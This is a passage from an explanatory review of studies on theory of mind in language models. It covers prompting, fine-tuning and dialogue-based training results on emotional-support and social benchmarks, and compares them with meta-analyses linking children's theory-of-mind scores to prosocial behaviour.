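| Model | Hi-ToM | ChatBench | MentalChat16K | ESC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.0 | 83.2 | 7.37 | 7.36 |
| with Foresee and Reflect | 50.7 | 83.4 | 7.58 ↑ | 7.54 ↑ |
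| with Perspective Taking | 51.3 | 82.6 | 7.58 ↑ | 7.42 ↑ |
| with fine-tuning | 52.0 | 83.3 | 7.40 | 7.47 ↑ |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.5 | 71.4 | 7.37 | 7.45 |
| with Foresee and Reflect | 38.8 | 71.0 | 7.39 | 7.50 |
| with Perspective Taking | 37.5 | 69.9 | 7.49 ↑ | 7.53 ↑ |
| with fine-tuning | 38.1 | 69.6 | 7.36 | 7.39 ↓ |
| with reinforcement learning | – | 70.8 | 7.38 | 7.39 ↓ |

No technique significantly improved performance on any goal-oriented task. Fine-tuning significantly lowered Llama's physics score, from 74.8% to 68.2%, but with dozens of comparisons, one result like this could easily be chance. Foresee and Reflect raised GPT-4o's moral reasoning score from 76.2% to 80.5%, but the gain was not quite significant.

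In emotional support, GPT-4o improved significantly in five of the six comparisons. Foresee and Reflect raised all seven of its ratings on both datasets. Llama improved with Perspective Taking, but fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each lowered some of its ratings. Reinforcement learning lowered its ethics rating by 0.35 on MentalChat16K and 0.40 on ESC. Its safety rating fell on ESC after either kind of training, but rose on MentalChat16K after fine-tuning.

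### One hundred people and their rankings

Gong and colleagues also asked 100 people to judge the models, 50 for each model family. Each participant picked a topic, such as a breakup, a job crisis or trouble sleeping, and had a three-round conversation about it. In each round, they ranked anonymous replies from all the versions of one model, and the conversation continued from the reply they liked best.

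The participants showed no significant preference. The average ranks for GPT-4o ranged from 2.43 for Perspective Taking to 2.56 for fine-tuning, with the original at 2.53. For Llama, they ranged from 2.88 for Perspective Taking to 3.09 for the original.

Gong and colleagues planned for enough participants to detect a Kendall's W of 0.10. W measures how much people's rankings agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With four versions, a W of 0.10 could mean that people gave one version an average rank of 1.9 and the other three 2.7. The study could detect a fairly clear favourite but would often miss a preference half that size.

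The participants also compared single replies more than whole conversations. If a version misunderstood someone in the first round, the mistake didn't carry into the second, because the conversation continued from another version's reply.

Some of their comments concern theory of mind more directly than the rankings do. Several people complained that the models suggested things they had already tried. One said the models "just jump into solutions" when they should have asked questions first. Moore and colleagues had seen the same tendency not to ask questions in their persuasion game.

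### How far the trial tests the claim

Gong and colleagues conclude that gains on static benchmarks do not always carry over to interaction. This fits their results, but GPT-4o gained little on the static benchmark to begin with. Its Hi-ToM score rose by at most three points across 1,200 questions, which could be chance. We shouldn't expect a technique that barely improves theory of mind to improve anything else.

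Llama after reinforcement learning is a better test of whether vignette scores predict live performance. Its score rose from 60.5% to 80.6% on ToMi, another set of stories in the tradition of the Sally-Anne task, though part of that gain may come from practice with the format, since the model had trained on similar stories. It did not improve significantly on any goal-oriented task, its overall rating on ESC fell, and participants ranked it first in 11% of rounds, compared with 19% for the original Llama.

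Mathematics and physics tasks may also leave little room for theory of mind to help, because a tutor who knows the answer can often explain it without considering what the student believes. With only 100 coding problems, the margin of error on the difference between two versions can be as large as 14 percentage points, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

The gains in emotional support have the opposite problem, because a reply can sound more empathetic without being better informed about the person. For example, "That must be exhausting" suits almost anyone with a sleep problem. The Foresee and Reflect prompt also includes an instruction to keep a "helpful, engaging, and supportive tone", which could raise the ratings by itself. To test this, Gong and colleagues would need a control prompt with the same tone instruction but without the reasoning about the user.

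In both families, different techniques produced the largest gains on Hi-ToM and in emotional support. For GPT-4o, fine-tuning raised the story score most, while Foresee and Reflect did best with users. This suggests that the prompts helped by improving something other than the ability the stories measure.

Both models date from 2024, and newer ones might benefit more from such training. The result agrees with the one from Decrypto, where ExploreToM-8B played no better than the model Sclar and colleagues built it from.

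### Training on dialogue instead of stories

Training that involves other people's mental states can improve interaction when the training takes place in dialogue. In *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained three small models for SOTOPIA. They stopped each practice conversation after at most four turns and had the model write two descriptions of the mental states, including what the partner might believe or want, and two replies for each description. They then simulated up to four more turns, and another model scored how well both sides achieved their goals. The descriptions and replies that led to the best scores became the training data.

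The table gives goal scores out of 10 on SOTOPIA's hard scenarios, where each agent talked to a copy of itself.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.96 | 5.26 | 4.22 |
| Prompted to describe mental states first | 5.27 | 5.86 | 4.80 |
| Trained on the replies only | 5.23 | 5.70 | 4.85 |
| Trained on the descriptions and the replies | 5.88 | 6.32 | 5.68 |

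Training on the replies alone is a useful control because it uses the same successful conversations. The difference between the last two rows, about 0.6 to 0.8 points in every model, should therefore come from the descriptions of mental states.

But Hwang and colleagues chose the descriptions for how well the conversation went, not for their accuracy. A description such as "she is cold and would accept a compromise" may lead to a good reply even if the partner had something else in mind. The scores also average both agents' goal scores, and both agents had been trained. When the trained 3B model talked to four different untrained partners, its own goal score averaged 3.77, compared with 3.85 for the version that only had the prompt. The trained 7B model still scored higher than its prompt-only version, 4.29 to 4.02.

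These results are evidence that thinking about a partner can help an agent in conversation. But the models learned from dialogues and their outcomes, so the results don't support training on vignettes.

### From a right answer to a right action

To find out whether a model acts on the beliefs it can report, researchers have to compare its answer and its action in the same situation. Averages are not enough. Suppose an agent plays Omar in 100 versions of the dinner scene. It answers the probe about Kailey's belief correctly in 80 of them and does the right thing in 54. These totals fit two very different agents:

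| | Acts correctly when its answer was right | Acts correctly when its answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 54 of 80 | 0 of 20 |
| Agent 2 | 34 of 80 | 20 of 20 |

Agent 1 acts correctly only when it has understood Kailey, but Agent 2 acts correctly more often when it has misunderstood her, so it must be choosing its actions in some other way. Someone who sees only the benchmark totals of 80% and 54% can't tell the two agents apart.

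Most of the evidence from play shows that models can answer correctly about a partner and still act wrongly. In rock-paper-scissors, the models that Riemer and colleagues tested could predict a repetitive partner's moves and still fail to beat it. In EnactToM, agents that had failed the task could often still report what their partners knew. Neither result shows how much more likely a model is to act correctly when it answers correctly.

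Saxena and colleagues studied a nearby question with stories. They call recognising a mental state explicit theory of mind and using it to predict or judge behaviour applied theory of mind, and they measure the gap as the difference in accuracy:

$$\Delta_{\text{gap}} = \text{acc}(\text{explicit}) - \text{acc}(\text{applied})$$

On SimpleToM, Llama-3.1-8B recognised mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted the resulting behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, so the model was making a consistent mistake. In the crisps example, the mistake would be to say that Mary doesn't know about the mould and then predict that she will report it. GPT-oss-20B, an open model from 2025, got only 3.1% of the judgement questions right.

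A reminder of the character's mental state raised Llama's accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%. Saxena and colleagues also tried training the model briefly on an answered question from the same group of scenarios just before each test question. This training alone raised accuracy only to 37.1%, and combining it with the reminder gave 69.7%. Much of the gap thus came from the model not using information it could already report. Saxena and colleagues caution that such a recovery does not prove that the model had all the necessary knowledge from the start.

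Showing Llama answered examples raised its score on predicting behaviour to 66.0% but lowered its score on judgements from 26.2% to 14.0%. The gap also depends on the benchmark. It was at most 8.5 points on OpenToM, which has longer stories, and on DynToM, where mental states change over time, one of the three models did better on the applied questions.

These tests are still static. But a model that needs a reminder to connect two questions about the same short story will probably also need one in the middle of a conversation about wine, where nobody has just asked what Kailey knows. A scaffold can supply that reminder on every turn.

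*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) reports a similar lack of connection in a larger model. GPT-4o's predictions of people's actions were largely consistent with the principles of human action prediction. But it did less well in a different setting with the same logical structure, and its predictions of actions did not fit its own inferences about mental states. A correct answer to one of these questions was therefore weaker evidence than expected about its answer to the other.

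### How well children's scores predict their behaviour

Psychologists have much more data on whether theory of mind tests predict social behaviour. Imuta, Henry and colleagues (2016), in *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood*, combined 76 studies of 6,432 children aged 2 to 12. Children with higher theory of mind scores were more likely to help, cooperate with and comfort others, but the correlation was only 0.19. The correlation was about the same whether or not the test involved false beliefs.

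If both scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.19 means that a child in the upper half on theory of mind has a 56% chance of being in the upper half on prosocial behaviour. With a correlation of 0.6, the chance would be about 70%. Gong and colleagues cite this meta-analysis as part of their argument that theory of mind is associated with social competence and cooperation. The meta-analysis supports a link, but Imuta and colleagues describe that link as relatively weak.

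A newer meta-analysis by Qiu, Gao and colleagues (2024), *Theory of mind, empathy, and prosocial behavior in children and adolescent*, found a slightly stronger correlation between theory of mind and prosocial behaviour. Across 24 studies of 16,265 people aged 2 to 19, it was 0.24, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.31. The correlation was 0.28 when children rated their own behaviour, 0.17 when teachers did and 0.12 when parents did, but these differences were not significant. Qiu and colleagues also cite correlations between theory of mind and popularity among other children (0.19) and aggression (−0.08).

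They describe theory of mind as a neutral tool that a child needs some motive to use for someone's benefit. Empathy correlated more strongly with prosocial behaviour, at 0.36. In one experiment in *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior*, a stranger asked young people for help with an extra task. Better theory of mind was associated with more helping among children and less among adolescents.

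Helpfulness is therefore a different outcome from skill at tracking what others know. A child who understands what a friend believes may use this to tell a convincing lie, as a good Mafia player would. The low correlations show that even a valid test can be a poor guide to social behaviour when that behaviour depends on so much else. False-belief tests may still measure theory of mind in children.

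General ability complicates the human evidence too. In *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, Devine and Hughes combined 102 studies of 9,994 children aged 3 to 6 and found a moderate association between false-belief scores and executive function, the set of skills that includes working memory and self-control. A child who can hold back an impulse may do better both on the Sally-Anne task and at taking turns.

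Studies of training in children are a less informative comparison. *Training children's theory of mind* (2016) combined 45 studies of 1,529 children and found that training raised theory-of-mind test scores by 0.75 standard deviations compared with control activities. That is a sizeable gain, but it doesn't show that the children treated anyone differently afterwards.

Momentè and colleagues compared eight models. If vignette scores predicted models' live performance only as well as children's scores predict prosocial behaviour, a study would need about 215 models to have an 80% chance of detecting the link.
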